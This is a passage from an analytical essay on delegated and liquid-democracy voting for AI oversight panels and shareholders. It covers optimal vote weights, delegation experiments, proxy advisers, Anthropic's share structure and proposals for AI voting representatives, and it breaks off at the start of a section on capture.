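The best possible weights follow from the odds. When independent voters agree, their odds of being right multiply, and multiplying odds is the same as adding their logarithms. The ideal weight of a voter with competence p is therefore

log(p ÷ (1 − p)),

provided that both options were equally likely to be correct before anyone voted. A voter with a competence of one half has a weight of zero, since their vote carries no information. In this panel a specialist's ideal weight is about 2.2 times that of another member, far less than the weight they get if the other six all delegate. If the three specialists oppose the other six, the odds are 4³ = 64 for the specialists' view and about 1.86⁶ = 41 for the others', so the specialists should win. If only two specialists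 agree, they should still win unless at least five of the six others side with the third. With these weights, the panel is right 91.8% of the time.

The calculation changes if each of the six has only a 0.55 probability of being right, or odds of 1.22 to 1. Even when all six agree, their combined odds are about 3.3 to 1, less than one specialist's 4 to 1. The most accurate rule is then to follow the majority of the three specialists, which is what delegating to them does.

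| How the panel votes | Specialists 0.8, others 0.65 | Specialists 0.8, others 0.55 | Everyone 0.65 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine equal votes | 90.4% | 80.6% | 82.8% |
| One delegation to each specialist, three others vote | 90.6% | 87.7% | 76.5% |
| Two delegations to each specialist | 89.6% | 89.6% | 71.8% |
| All votes to one specialist | 80.0% | 80.0% | 65.0% |
| Ideal weights | 91.8% | 89.6% | 82.8% |

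In the last column, the supposed specialists are no better than anyone else, and full delegation to them lowers the panel's accuracy by 11 percentage points. That is about as much as full delegation raises accuracy when the other six members really are weak. Giving all the votes to one person is the worst choice in every column.

If the three specialists are right 80% of the time, full delegation to them breaks even when the other six members are right about 64% of the time. The right decision therefore depends on whether those six are right 60% or 68% of the time. Estimating one member's competence to within five percentage points at 95% confidence takes about 370 scored judgements, and no AI panel is likely to have that many for each member. Partial delegation is the least risky option because it comes close to the best result in the first two columns and loses only about half as much as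 full delegation in the third.

### When voters make the same mistake

All of these figures assume independent mistakes. Experts may well be wrong together, because they often read the same reports, learned the same methods and trust the same tests. Gilbert, Schmid and colleagues (2026) study a simple form of this problem in *Liquid democracy under vote correlation*. Members delegate first, then some public information appears, such as an audit or a misleading report, and then the delegates vote. Each voter has a separate competence for each kind of information. Voters judge independently once the information is out, but it can push many of them in the same direction.

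In their first example, the report is equally likely to be good or bad. Most voters have a 60% chance of being right in either case. One person is always right after a good report but only 40% of the time after a bad one, which averages 70%. If everyone votes directly, a large group is almost certain to be right in both cases. If everyone delegates to the person with the highest average, the group is only as accurate as that person, so it is right 40% of the time after a bad report.

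In the second example, contrary to the usual advice, the group does better when voters delegate to people with lower average competence. Half of the voters have a steady competence of 0.6. The other half have 0.3 after a bad report and are always right after a good one. The two reports are equally likely, so these changeable voters average 0.65. With direct voting, a bad report lowers the group's average competence to 0.45, and a large group then almost always decides wrongly, so it is right only about half the time overall. If each changeable voter delegates to a different steady voter, a large group is almost certain to be right after either report, because a bad report no longer affects half of the votes at once.

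Gilbert and colleagues conclude that a delegate's average record isn't enough. Their safest rule lets a voter delegate only to someone who is clearly better in both cases, but such people may be rare. A looser rule also accepts delegates who are much better in one case and only slightly worse in the other. Suppose "much better" means at least 20 percentage points and "slightly worse" means at most 10. If a voter tosses a coin to choose the case in which the delegate should be strong, expected competence rises by at least 5 points in either case, because half of 20 minus half of 10 is 5. This raises average competence, but a few people can still end up with many of the votes. The rules also require a trustworthy source of information about who does well in which case. Gilbert and colleagues suggest a reputation or certification system and leave its design to future work.

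A similar report could mislead the panel of nine. Suppose the three specialists rely on a developer's test report, and one report in ten is misleading. Each specialist is right only 20% of the time after a misleading report and about 87% of the time after an accurate one, so their average competence is still 0.8. The other six members do not read the report, so their competence stays at 0.65. Overall, full delegation to the specialists is now right 86.7% of the time and equal votes 88.9%, a small difference. But when the report is misleading, which is the kind of problem an oversight panel exists to catch, the three delegates reach the correct decision only 10% of the time, compared with 50% for nine equal votes.

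Equal votes protect a panel only if the other members have their own sources. If the EU's scientific panel relies on three members' account of confidential company documents, an alert may receive 60 votes but reflect at most three independent judgements. Formal delegation would then change little, and the panel would gain more from a second team with its own access to the evidence.

### When nobody can score competence

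Butterworth and Booth expect delegation to improve with time, because members will look back at past votes and stop trusting delegates who were often wrong. This requires members to eventually learn which votes were right, and in AI oversight they often don't. If a panel halts a system, nobody learns whether it would have been safe. If the panel approves it and it causes no harm, the approval may have been right or merely lucky. Only a disaster clearly shows who was wrong, and by then it is too late for members to use that knowledge to prevent it.

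A panel can score its members on narrower questions whose answers become known, such as whether a second laboratory will reproduce a test result, or whether a model will pass a particular test within six months. These scores are better evidence of competence than fame is. But someone who predicts test results well may still be poor at judging an unprecedented danger, and a few dozen predictions are too few to distinguish a competence of 0.65 from one of 0.55. Without reliable scores, the calculations support spreading delegated votes over several people who use different evidence.

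The models also weight both kinds of mistake equally, although approving a dangerous system can be far worse than halting a safe one. A panel can allow for this by letting a minority halt a system. In the nine-member panel with three members of competence 0.8 and six of competence 0.65, assume that these competences are the same for dangerous and safe systems. If any three members can call a halt, the panel halts 99.6% of dangerous systems but also 54% of safe ones. With majority voting, it halts 90.4% of dangerous systems and 9.6% of safe ones. The members' competence does not determine how many false alarms are worth accepting to avoid one disaster.

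Many decisions also have more than two options. A panel might approve a system, approve it with restrictions, delay it or refuse it. Kahng and colleagues explain that their results do not carry over easily to three or more options, because many voting rules are then possible and the model needs a new account of how people make mistakes. A member who prefers a delay and a member who prefers a refusal both think the system is unsafe to release now, but a simple count records their votes under different options.

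Competence has no meaning for questions without a correct answer. Kahng and colleagues give the example of two economic policies, one of which is objectively better only after somebody has picked a measure, such as national income in ten years. Whether an AI system is safe enough likewise has no correct answer until somebody picks a measure. For such questions, delegation helps only if the delegate votes as the delegator would have wanted to, which is the standard in Green-Armytage's model.

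An oversight body could therefore split a decision into two votes. Members would first vote on a limit themselves, such as how much a model may increase a novice's chance of making a biological weapon. They could then delegate the vote on whether a particular model exceeds it. Since the evidence will rarely be conclusive, members should also decide, when they set the limit, how much doubt is enough to halt a system.

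## How well people delegate in experiments

Delegation improves a decision only if people pick better-informed delegates and enough people still vote for themselves. The formal models assume people behave this way, and two research teams have tested whether real groups do. A team of economists, mostly at Columbia University, found that people delegated far too often, so their groups would have decided slightly better if everyone had voted. Another team, mainly at MIT and Harvard, found that people chose delegates fairly well and that their groups became a little more accurate with delegation.

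### A laboratory test with known experts

The Columbia team first reported its experiments in *Liquid Democracy. Two Experiments on Delegation in Voting* (Campbell, Casella and colleagues, 2022). The fullest account is *Liquid Democracy or Direct Democracy?* (Mooers, Campbell and colleagues, 2026). In the laboratory experiment, 300 people, mostly students, joined by video call and played in groups of five or 15. In each round, the computer hid a prize in one of two boxes and sent each participant a private message that named one box and gave the probability that the message was right. One group member in five was an expert, whose message was right 70% of the time. For everyone else, the computer drew the message's accuracy at random between 50% and 70%.

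In some rounds ordinary members could vote or delegate, and the computer gave each delegated vote to a random expert. In other rounds they could vote or abstain. Experts always voted, and the majority chose the box. Everyone wanted the same result, and the computer reassigned the experts each round. Participants played 40 rounds and earned $25.50 on average. In a second version, the computer sometimes counted everyone's own vote, so the researchers could see how the delegators would have voted.

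This design is useful because theory predicts how much people should delegate. Mooers and colleagues prove that some delegation beats universal voting in any finite group of this kind with at least two ordinary members. A member whose message is barely better than a coin toss contributes almost nothing by voting, so the group gains if that vote goes to an expert. Abstention does not always improve on universal voting. In this experiment, both delegation and abstention could help if members used them sparingly.

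| Expected share of correct decisions | Group of 5, one expert | Group of 15, three experts |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone votes | 71.7% | 83.2% |
| Ordinary members delegate at the best rate | 73.1% | 84.3% |
| Ordinary members abstain at the best rate | 72.4% | 84.9% |
| All ordinary members delegate | 70.0% | 76.7% |
| All ordinary members abstain | 70.0% | 78.4% |

The best rate of delegation is 22% in the small group and 16% in the large one, while the best rate of abstention is about 40% in both. The possible gains from delegation are also much smaller than the possible losses. In the group of 15, delegation can add at most about one percentage point but can subtract more than six.

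### Why too much delegation costs accuracy

A member whose message is right 60% of the time should delegate to an expert who is right 70% of the time if only the two of them are deciding. In a group of five, the member's choice matters only when it changes the result, and how often the expert is right in those cases depends on what the others do.

If everyone else votes, the member's choice matters when the other four split two against two. Delegating then makes the expert's side win. That side is right about 61% of the time, so the member should delegate if their own message is less accurate than that. If one other person has already delegated, the expert has two votes, and the member's choice matters only when both remaining members oppose the expert. The expert is then right only about 51% of the time, so almost everyone should vote. If two others have delegated, the expert has three of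 the five votes and decides alone.

Members choose without knowing what the others will do. The best rule for them all to follow is to delegate only if their own message is right less than about 54% of the time. If everyone does this, the expert controls a majority of the votes in about 20% of rounds.

Laboratory participants delegated two to three and a half times as often as was theoretically optimal for the accuracies they had drawn. The paper's regressions imply that ordinary members in groups of five delegated about 53% of the time in the first version of the experiment and 80% in the second. At those rates, an expert would control a majority in about 73% of rounds in the first version and 97% in the second, so the other members' messages would usually not affect the outcome. Abstention rates, by contrast, were close to the optimum.

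Mooers and colleagues suggest two mistakes that could explain the difference. People may overlook how much information the group loses when several members rely on the same expert. They may also compare themselves only with the expert and forget that others are delegating too, whereas the option to abstain makes them think about who will be left to vote. Well-informed members' choices support the second explanation. In groups of five, ordinary members whose messages were at least 65% accurate still delegated more than 37% of the time but abstained only 9% of the time.

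The results give little support to another possible explanation, that participants delegated because they feared too many badly informed people would vote. Participants learned after each round how many others had delegated or abstained, but with one exception this had no significant effect on what they did next.

### What delegation did to the results

Delegation produced fewer correct decisions than universal voting in three of the four laboratory comparisons, and abstention did at least as well as universal voting in all four. None of these differences was statistically significant. The rules usually led to the same result, and delegation changed only about a quarter of decisions. With 240 decisions, the margin of error is therefore about six percentage points, several times larger than any gain the theory predicts.

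To compare the voting rules more clearly, the researchers simulated each experiment 100,000 times, drawing participants at random and forming new groups from the choices they had made. They then looked only at decisions where two rules gave different results. In groups of five, the most common result across the simulations was that delegation was right in 46% of those decisions and universal voting in 54%. The two rules disagreed about a quarter of the time, so delegation was about two percentage points less accurate overall. In groups of 15, delegation was about one point less accurate than universal voting, while abstention was about two points more accurate.

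These replays give only modest evidence against delegation in the laboratory. For groups of five, universal voting did better in 85% of the replays in the first version of the experiment but only 55% in the second. The replays also add no new participants, so they repeat any peculiarities of the original ones.

### When nobody knows how accurate they are

Seeing exact percentages might have led participants to compare their messages with the expert's, so Mooers and colleagues ran a second experiment online, with 550 people and no stated probabilities. Participants watched 300 dots for one second. Most moved at random, but 3% or 5% moved together, and participants had to judge whether these were going left or right. In half of the experiment they then chose whether to vote or delegate, and in the other half whether to vote or abstain. They did 120 of these tasks and earned $4.92 on average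 for about 20 minutes.

The groups had five, 15 or 125 members. The experts were the fifth of each group who had scored highest on the previous 40 tasks. They were only slightly more accurate than the others, partly because a high score on 40 tasks may be luck. In the smaller groups, the experts were right 63% of the time and the others 58%. Participants judged their own accuracy correctly on average, but overestimated the experts' accuracy by eight to 11 percentage points.

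Theory cannot determine how much delegation is best when the probabilities are unknown. Participants delegated about half of the time and abstained between a quarter and a third of the time, according to the paper's regressions. Under all three rules, accuracy rose from about 65% in groups of five to between 90% and 95% in the group of 125. Universal voting was the most accurate at every size. The table shows how often universal voting also did better in the replays, counting only decisions on which the rules disagreed.

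| Experiment and group size | Universal voting beat delegation | Universal voting beat abstention |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory, 5 | 70% of replays | 44% of replays |
| Laboratory, 15 | 67% | 31% |
| Moving dots, 5 | 87% | 58% |
| Moving dots, 15 | 97% | 69% |
| Moving dots, 125 | 95% | 48% |

The case against delegation is stronger here than in the laboratory, although only one group tested each voting rule at the largest group size. Abstention did about as well as universal voting. It is also a simpler alternative for an expert panel, because poorly informed members can step aside without giving anyone more than one vote. Abstention works this way only if the panel decides by a majority of votes cast, which the EU's scientific panel does not do for formal alerts.

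### Groups who know one another

Experts are rarely labelled outside laboratories, so members of a real liquid democracy have to work out for themselves who is well informed. Revel, Halpern and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Liquid Democracy in Practice* with 101 people in six groups of 11 to 32. Members of each group had some social ties, and the groups included a research group, a sports team and university classes. The tasks were to identify landmarks, match music to films, explain English idioms, predict sports results and follow a ball hidden under moving cups. For each topic, participants decided whether to vote themselves or name a delegate before seeing the questions. They later answered the questions they had delegated, so the researchers could compare the delegated result with universal voting.

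Participants delegated 28% of the time. Those who answered for themselves were about eight percentage points more accurate than those who delegated, and delegates were about six points more accurate than the people who chose them. No one accumulated many votes. Delegation raised the share of correct votes in all six groups, with gains ranging from 0.4 points in a class whose members did not all know one another to 3.5 points in a financial association. The groups were too small for these gains to be statistically significant.

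The results also depended on the topic. Delegation consistently helped with idioms and sports predictions, where the people who delegated knew less than those who voted. It did poorly with film music, where those who voted were no more accurate than those who delegated. People may mistake confidence for knowledge. On sports predictions, delegates were 25 points more confident than the people who chose them but only about four points more accurate, and the accuracy gap could be due to chance. Revel and colleagues caution that they asked about confidence only after participants had chosen, so the choice may have influenced the answers.

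A larger study followed, with 168 people in six new groups of 14 to 50 and again no payment for correct answers. *Tracking Truth with Liquid Democracy* (Berinsky, Halpern and colleagues, 2025) reports that participants delegated in 505 of 1,096 cases, just under half. Less competent people delegated more. By the fitted formula, someone who is right 43% of the time delegates about 61% of the time, and someone who is right 88% of the time delegates about 36% of the time. More competent people were also more likely to receive delegations, but the link was weak, with a rank correlation of 0.17, where 1 is a perfect match.

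This matches the most realistic of the patterns that Halpern and colleagues had proved safe for large groups. Votes were fairly widely spread in 31 of the 32 delegation graphs. As a rule of thumb, the number of people who together controlled half the votes was about the square root of the group's size, or about seven people in a group of 50. In one experiment, however, a single participant received more than half the votes. A body that votes on serious matters would have to guard against that, even if it is rare.

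Berinsky and colleagues conclude that groups were more likely to find the right answer with delegation than without it. Mooers and colleagues note that the improvement was not statistically significant and that the study had few data points. The experiment is therefore better evidence about whom people choose as delegates than about whether delegation improves group decisions.

### Why both results can hold

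Part of the disagreement comes from how the teams measured accuracy. Revel and colleagues scored a group by its share of correct votes, weighted by delegations, while Mooers and colleagues counted how often the majority was right. Delegation can raise the first figure and lower the second. In the laboratory group of five, members are right 62% of the time on average, and the majority is right 71.7% of the time when everyone votes. If everyone delegates to the expert, the weighted share of correct votes rises to 70% and the majority's accuracy falls to 70%.

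The groups also spread their votes differently. Berinsky and colleagues' participants, who were acquaintances, could delegate to anyone, while in the Columbia experiments only one member in five could receive a delegated vote. This difference probably matters more than how often people delegate, which was almost as often among the acquaintances as among the people who watched the dots.

The advantage of experts also varies by task. In Berinsky and colleagues' data, the least competent sixth of participants were right 43% of the time on average and the most competent sixth 88%. In the dots experiment, experts were only a few points better than everyone else. Mooers and colleagues calculate that if the expert in a group of five were right 90% of the time and the others between 50% and 70%, the best use of either delegation or abstention would raise accuracy by 14% compared with universal voting.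 Delegation thus helps most when knowledge is very uneven and members can tell who has it. Knowledge on an expert panel might be that uneven for a specialised question, such as one about toxins. For a question that everyone on the panel has studied, the Columbia results are the better guide.

### Conditions that the experiments left out

The participants in these studies were students, online workers and members of existing groups, and most of the questions took seconds to answer. None of the studies tested a professional panel. Members of an oversight panel read evidence for weeks and discuss it before voting, whereas Mooers and colleagues' model rules out communication. Discussion might help members recognise who is well informed, or it might lead them all to make the same mistake.

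The stakes were also small. Participants earned an average of about 50 cents per round in the laboratory, a few cents at most per task when watching the dots, and nothing for correct answers in the groups of acquaintances. People who could be blamed for a disaster might study harder and delegate less, or delegate more to share the blame. Picking the wrong box was equally costly whichever box held the prize, and nobody in these experiments stood to gain from a wrong answer.

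No human experiment here compared visible with hidden delegations. In the Columbia experiments, popularity could not influence the choice of delegate because the computer picked the expert at random. Random selection spreads votes more evenly than letting people see who is already popular, so the losses from delegation could be larger in practice. Simulations of the vote in Aarau suggest that visibility matters a great deal.

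A panel could collect some of this evidence itself using Revel and colleagues' method. Members who delegate would also record how they would have voted, and the panel would later compare the delegated and direct results on questions whose answers become known. Detecting a gain or loss of two percentage points in accuracy would take several thousand decisions, but a few dozen would be enough to show whether members delegate half of their votes and whether most of those votes go to the same person.

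## Shareholder proxies and votes at AI companies

Shareholder proxy voting is the oldest large system of delegated voting, and shareholders have far more at stake than the participants in these experiments did. It applies directly to AI developers, because anyone can buy shares in Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and, since November 2026, Anthropic.

### From the saver to the voting adviser

An index fund buys shares in every company on a list such as the S&P 500. The fund holds the shares, so its investors normally have no vote. The fund's manager, most often BlackRock, Vanguard or State Street, votes at each company's annual meeting. Many managers also buy voting recommendations from proxy advisers. Two advisers, ISS and Glass Lewis, control more than 90% of the US market for this advice, according to Morrison Foerster's *White House Issues Executive Order on Proxy Advisory Firm Oversight*.

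The saver chooses only the first link in this chain of delegation, usually because of the fund's fees. The adviser never formally holds a vote and has influence only because managers follow its advice.

Nobody in the chain has much reason to study each vote. Say 5% of the saver's fund is in a company worth $1 trillion, and a better decision would raise the company's value by 0.1%. The saver's $500 stake would gain 50 cents. A manager that holds 8% of the company would gain $80 million for its clients, but at a fee of 0.05% a year, its own income would rise by only $40,000 a year. At a company worth $10 billion, it would rise by $400. Rival funds that track the same index would gain just as much without doing any work. Managers therefore have some reason to study votes at the largest AI companies and almost none at smaller ones.

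The best argument for using a proxy adviser is that it can spread the cost of its research over many clients. However, clients pay for the advice whether or not it benefits the company. Advisers must also cover the hundreds of proposals that shareholders submit each year.

### How many votes the largest managers cast

The best-known estimate of the managers' power, now dated, comes from *The Specter of the Giant Three* (2019) by the law professors Lucian Bebchuk and Scott Hirst. They estimated that BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street together owned about a fifth of the average S&P 500 company but cast about a quarter of the votes because, as in token voting, turnout among other holders was low. They projected that the three managers would cast about 34% of the votes within a decade and 41% within two decades.

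The managers' holdings have grown. BlackRock's clients alone held about $8.9 trillion in public shares in June 2026, more than 90% of it in index strategies, according to BlackRock's *Investment Stewardship Voting Spotlight*. This does not prove that BlackRock casts a larger share of the votes, because rising prices also increased the value of everyone else's shares.

The standard estimate of an adviser's influence comes from Nadya Malenko and Yao Shen (2016), who studied votes on executives' pay in 2010 and 2011. ISS examined a company's pay more closely if its share returns fell below a cut-off, so companies just below the cut-off were more likely to get a negative recommendation than almost identical companies just above it. By comparing the two groups, Malenko and Shen found that a negative recommendation from ISS, which owned none of the shares, reduced support by about 25 percentage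 points. That is roughly as many votes as Bebchuk and Hirst attributed to the three largest managers together.

### Giving the choice back to investors

The largest asset managers now let some investors choose how the fund votes on their behalf. Most of these investors pick a ready-made policy, such as one that favours climate action or follows Catholic teaching, rather than voting on individual proposals. The manager then applies that policy to their portion of the fund's shares.

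BlackRock's Voting Choice programme has attracted large sums but has not become more popular in relative terms. The table compares the figures BlackRock published in February 2024 with those for June 2026.

| BlackRock's index equity funds | February 2024 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Total assets | about $5.2 trillion | $8.79 trillion |
| Eligible for Voting Choice | $2.6 trillion | $3.96 trillion |
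| Clients using Voting Choice | $598 billion | $923 billion |
| Share of eligible assets | 23% | 23% |
| Share of all index equity | about 11.5% | 10.5% |

BlackRock opened the programme to individual investors during this period, but it still controls the votes on about nine-tenths of its index equity. Individuals seem much less interested than institutions. *Shareholder Democracy with AI Representatives* (Fulay, Demir and colleagues, 2025) reports that only 2% of eligible individual investors took part in Vanguard's pilot. Participation then more than doubled in 2025, and 22 million investors were eligible by the end of the year, according to BriefGlance's *Vanguard Broadens Proxy Voting Program, Nearing $3.6 Trillion in Assets*, a summary of a company announcement. If take-up rose from 2% to 5%, Vanguard would still decide for 95% of eligible investors.

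Investors who choose a voting policy may only be moving their votes from one powerful delegate to another. BlackRock lists 16 ready-made policies, and ISS and Glass Lewis wrote 14 of them. None is specifically about AI, so an investor mainly concerned with the safety of advanced AI would have to guess which general policy comes closest. Some large institutions can write their own policy or direct particular votes, but most small investors cannot.

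The economists Luigi Zingales and Oliver Hart have proposed an investor assembly as one alternative, together with Hélène Landemore, who also wants a citizens' assembly on AI. About 150 randomly chosen shareholders would discuss ethical trade-offs and write guidelines for the fund manager, which would give the manager better guidance on values than a menu of policies. Fulay and colleagues, who include Landemore, note that the investor assembly would have the usual drawbacks of randomly chosen assemblies and that powerful companies might try to influence it.

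### Washington turns on the advisers

On 11 December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that told three agencies, including the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US share markets, to increase their oversight of ISS and Glass Lewis. The order had no immediate effect on either firm, according to Gibson Dunn's *President Trump Issues Executive Order Addressing Proxy Advisors and Shareholder Proposals* (2025), but it increased the pressure on them and their clients.

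Both advisers had begun to change before the order. Skadden's *White House Executive Order* (2025) reports that Glass Lewis had announced it would end its single benchmark policy and give clients advice based on their own priorities. ISS had stopped generally recommending votes in favour of shareholder proposals on diversity, political donations, human rights and climate change, and now judges them case by case. The 25-point estimate is therefore partly out of date. If each client receives different advice, fewer votes will move together. But managers who stop using advisers must decide for themselves, and the largest managers are the ones with the staff to do so. Weakening ISS could thus leave BlackRock and Vanguard with more influence over other investors.

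In September 2026, the SEC proposed a change that would affect AI companies more directly. *Rescission of Rule 14a-8’s Federal Regulation of Shareholder Proposals* (2026) would abolish the federal rule that requires companies to include qualifying shareholder proposals in the voting papers they send to all shareholders. State law and each company's own rules would then determine what role such proposals have.

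A shareholder who returns the company's form appoints people chosen by the company to vote at the meeting. Under the same plan, if someone raises a proposal there that was not on the form, the company could vote those shares as it saw fit in more cases than it can now, unless the shareholder had opted out. If holders of 70% of the shares returned the form without opting out, and everyone else supported such a proposal for an AI safety audit, the company could defeat it by 70 to 30, even if most of the 70% would have supported it.

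The opt-out protects shareholders, but using it requires them to think in advance about proposals they haven't seen. In effect, management becomes the default delegate for those who don't pay attention.

The SEC has not yet adopted the change. Webb and Gambetta (2026), in *SEC shareholder proposal changes*, report that lawsuits could delay it, and that some investors fear states will compete for companies by offering them weaker shareholder rights. On 1 December the shareholder advocate James McRitchie published talking points for people lobbying Congress to oppose it.

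### AI-risk proposals and founders' extra votes

Shareholder proposals about AI usually ask the board for a report on a particular danger, such as misinformation or the misuse of personal data. Most are advisory, so the board may ignore even a majority vote. They are useful mainly for showing the board how many investors are worried.

Founders' extra votes make this signal hard to read. In 2024, for example, the investment firm Arjuna Capital proposed that Meta report on misinformation from generative AI, and about 17% of the votes supported it. That looks like a crushing defeat. But Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's founder, controls about 61% of the votes through shares that carry ten votes each. Support among the other shareholders is

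support among others = overall support ÷ (1 − founder's share of the votes).

If Zuckerberg voted against the proposal and all the other shareholders voted, about 44% of their votes (17 ÷ 39) supported it. If some of them did not vote, the percentage was higher. At Meta, a proposal can win a majority of the other shareholders' votes with about 20% of the total vote. At Alphabet, where Larry Page and Sergey Brin have long held a little over half the votes, a proposal needs about 25%.

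Amazon and Microsoft have one vote per share, so a 20% result there means that 20% of the shares voted supported the proposal. The large index managers matter more at these two companies. Bebchuk and Hirst estimated that these managers cast a quarter of the votes at the average large company. If they did so at Amazon or Microsoft and all opposed a proposal, it would need two-thirds of the remaining votes to pass.

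A founder with 61% of the votes decides every result, so the Banzhaf index gives the founder 100% of the power and everyone else none. Investors increasingly accept this. In 2025, 41% of US companies that went public had more than one class of share, compared with about 10% over the previous four and a half decades, according to *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026).

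### Who controls Anthropic

Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, went public in November 2026 with an unusual version of this arrangement that separates the power to choose most of the board from the power to decide nearly everything else shareholders vote on. Its prospectus, *Form S-1* (2026), filed in October, describes five classes of share.

| Class | Who holds it | What it can decide |
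|---|---|---|
| T (one share) | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of the board, four of seven directors |
| F (one share) | A company owned by the seven founders | Carries 50.1% of the votes on general matters, including the other three directors |
| A | The public, and the founders personally | Shares the remaining 49.9%, one vote per share |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Votes on a few specified matters |
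| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | Has no vote unless the law requires one |

The trust is meant to have five trustees with no financial interest in the company. In October it had four, including the global health executive Neil "Buddy" Shah, who chairs it, and the former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke. Neither the trust's share nor the founders' share gives its holder any of the profits.

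If a majority of the founders cannot agree on a position, their 50.1% divides in the same proportions as the Class A votes. For example, if Class A votes 70 to 30 for a proposal, the founders' votes also split 70 to 30 and the proposal passes. Index managers and voting advisers, who otherwise have almost no say at Anthropic, could then decide the result. The founders lose their share of the vote once fewer than three of them have remained at the company for 90 days.

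This structure removes several risks of ordinary shareholder voting. Nobody can gain control by buying shares, and issuing more shares does not dilute the founders' votes. An activist fund cannot force the company to release a model sooner. A voting adviser's mistake would not normally change the result of a vote. No single founder has control, whereas Zuckerberg controls Meta.

In exchange, a few people hold power that nobody can take back. Pirate Party members could withdraw their votes from a super-voter at any time, but Anthropic's public shareholders never gave the founders their votes, so they cannot withdraw them and can only sell their shares. If each group decides by majority, four of the seven founders and three of the four trustees can together choose the whole board.

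The founders' financial stake is also far smaller than their voting power. Based on Lichtenberg's figures, the seven own about 10% of the company, and they have pledged to give away 80% of their shares. That would leave them with about 2% of the company and at least 50.1% of the general vote. They would then gain less from a reckless but profitable release, and lose less from a decision that damaged the company.

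Despite its majority, the trust may not be able to stop a dangerous release. Its trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy (Popular AI, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*), so their main tool is to replace directors. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that the prospectus does not make clear who has the final say on releasing a powerful but dangerous model. The law scholar Kevin Frazier told Stokel-Walker that relying on five trustees is "a gamble of sorts" on their character.

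Vacancies can also weaken the trust. It had the right to choose a majority of the board, but in early October 2026 one of its four seats was empty, which left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by others. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, notes that under the rules then in force, the chief executive would have broken a tie.

Shareholders may also be able to override the trust. Its designers wrote in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) that a large enough majority of stockholders could change it, as a safeguard against bad trustees, and that the required majority would grow over time. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz concludes from the 2026 prospectus that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. If he is right, the trust is a strong check on outside investors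 but a weaker one on the founders, who also helped choose the first trustees. The founders would have the most reason to remove the trust during a dispute with it, when its independence would matter most.

OpenAI's history shows that formal votes are not always enough to control an AI company. In November 2023 its board fired the chief executive, Sam Altman, but reinstated him four days later after employees revolted and investors applied pressure. The board had the legal power to dismiss him but could not make the decision last. Today the non-profit OpenAI Foundation appoints and removes all the directors of the commercial company, and its safety committee can halt a release even if the model meets the company's own safety thresholds. Many of the foundation's directors also sit on the commercial board. The real test at both OpenAI and Anthropic will come when a safety decision is costly.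 Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question*, advises investors to ask whether the power to pause a release would hold if the company missed a revenue target.

When the founders' share disappears, Anthropic's board will divide into three groups whose members serve staggered three-year terms, according to *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report published by KSL. That would slow new shareholders' attempts to replace directors, and the trust would still choose the majority. But the change would also give the index managers a real vote on the other directors for the first time.

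### AI systems as delegates

Fund managers have begun to use AI for work they used to buy from voting advisers. In January 2026, The Wall Street Journal reported that JPMorgan's asset-management arm would stop using outside advisers for its US votes and rely on an in-house AI tool called Proxy IQ. Fund managers hired advisers mainly because of the cost of reading every proposal, which an AI tool reduces.

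Fulay and colleagues propose to go further and give each small investor an AI representative, built on a large language model. It would learn from an interview and a questionnaire what the investor cares about, predict how they would vote on each proposal, and explain its choice. The investor could correct it. The fund would then estimate its investors' overall support as

support = the sum over all investors of v_i × π_i,

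where v_i is investor i's share of the fund and π_i is the predicted probability that they would vote yes. Suppose a fund has three investors who own 50%, 30% and 20% of it, with predicted probabilities of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.9. Support is 0.30 + 0.06 + 0.18, or 54%. If the system first rounds each prediction to a yes or a no, support becomes 70%. The fund can then cast all its shares for the majority's choice or split them in proportion to support. These choices look technical, but they can change the result.

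The strongest argument for AI representatives is that most small investors now have no influence. An AI that is usually right about their views could represent them better than a manager who knows nothing about those views. Fulay and colleagues suggest testing the predictions against investors' real votes, which is a sensible first step, but have not yet done so. They also hope that later versions will predict how an investor would vote after careful study. Those predictions would be much harder to check, because nobody can observe the vote that a busy person would have cast with more time.

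Fulay and colleagues acknowledge several dangers. Language models can be better at predicting the views of majorities than those of minorities, though detailed information about each person seems to reduce the problem. It is unclear who would be legally responsible for a misrepresented vote. Investors might also stop paying attention, although many already pay so little attention that this may be a small loss.

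Fulay and colleagues overstate the case when they call such representatives "incorruptible". An AI representative can't take a bribe, but its maker can train it badly or in the maker's own interest, and the same fault would affect every investor who uses it, much as experts can share a mistake but on a larger scale. Suppose a fund has 10,000 investors with equal stakes, and the model's predictions of their votes are typically off by five percentage points. If the errors are independent, they nearly cancel out and the estimate of overall support is off by only about 0.05 points, but if the model underestimates everyone's support by five points, the overall estimate is also five points too low.

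Such an error can move many votes. Suppose the fund owns 10% of a company and its investors' true support for a proposal is 52%, but the model estimates 47%. If the fund votes all its shares with the predicted majority, 10% of the company's votes move from yes to no. If it splits its shares in proportion to the estimate, only 0.5% of the votes move. Splitting the votes is therefore the safer rule whenever one model makes all the predictions.

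The usual measures of concentration would miss this danger. If 10,000 people each had an AI representative with one vote, and every representative ran on the same model, the Gini coefficient would be zero and the effective number of delegates would be 10,000. A body that allows AI delegates would need to record which model each one runs on and count votes by model as well as by person.

The problem is worse at AI companies because they build the models that may cast the votes. Suppose a fund's AI representatives run on an Alphabet model when Alphabet's shareholders vote on whether the company should report on the dangers of its AI. Even a slight bias in the model's summary of the proposal could shift thousands of votes in Alphabet's favour, and each investor would see only one reasonable-sounding explanation. A safety panel would face the same risk if its members used a developer's own model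 to read the evidence about that developer. Running each ballot through models from two unrelated companies, and sending any disagreement to a person, would catch some of these errors, but not those that both models share.

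## How outsiders capture delegates

A biased AI model can shift thousands of votes without anyone intending it, but an interested party can also influence votes deliberately. The party captures a decision when it controls the outcome by paying, pressuring, employing or replacing the people who cast the votes. Delegation changes how many people the party must win over.

### Why concentration lowers the cost

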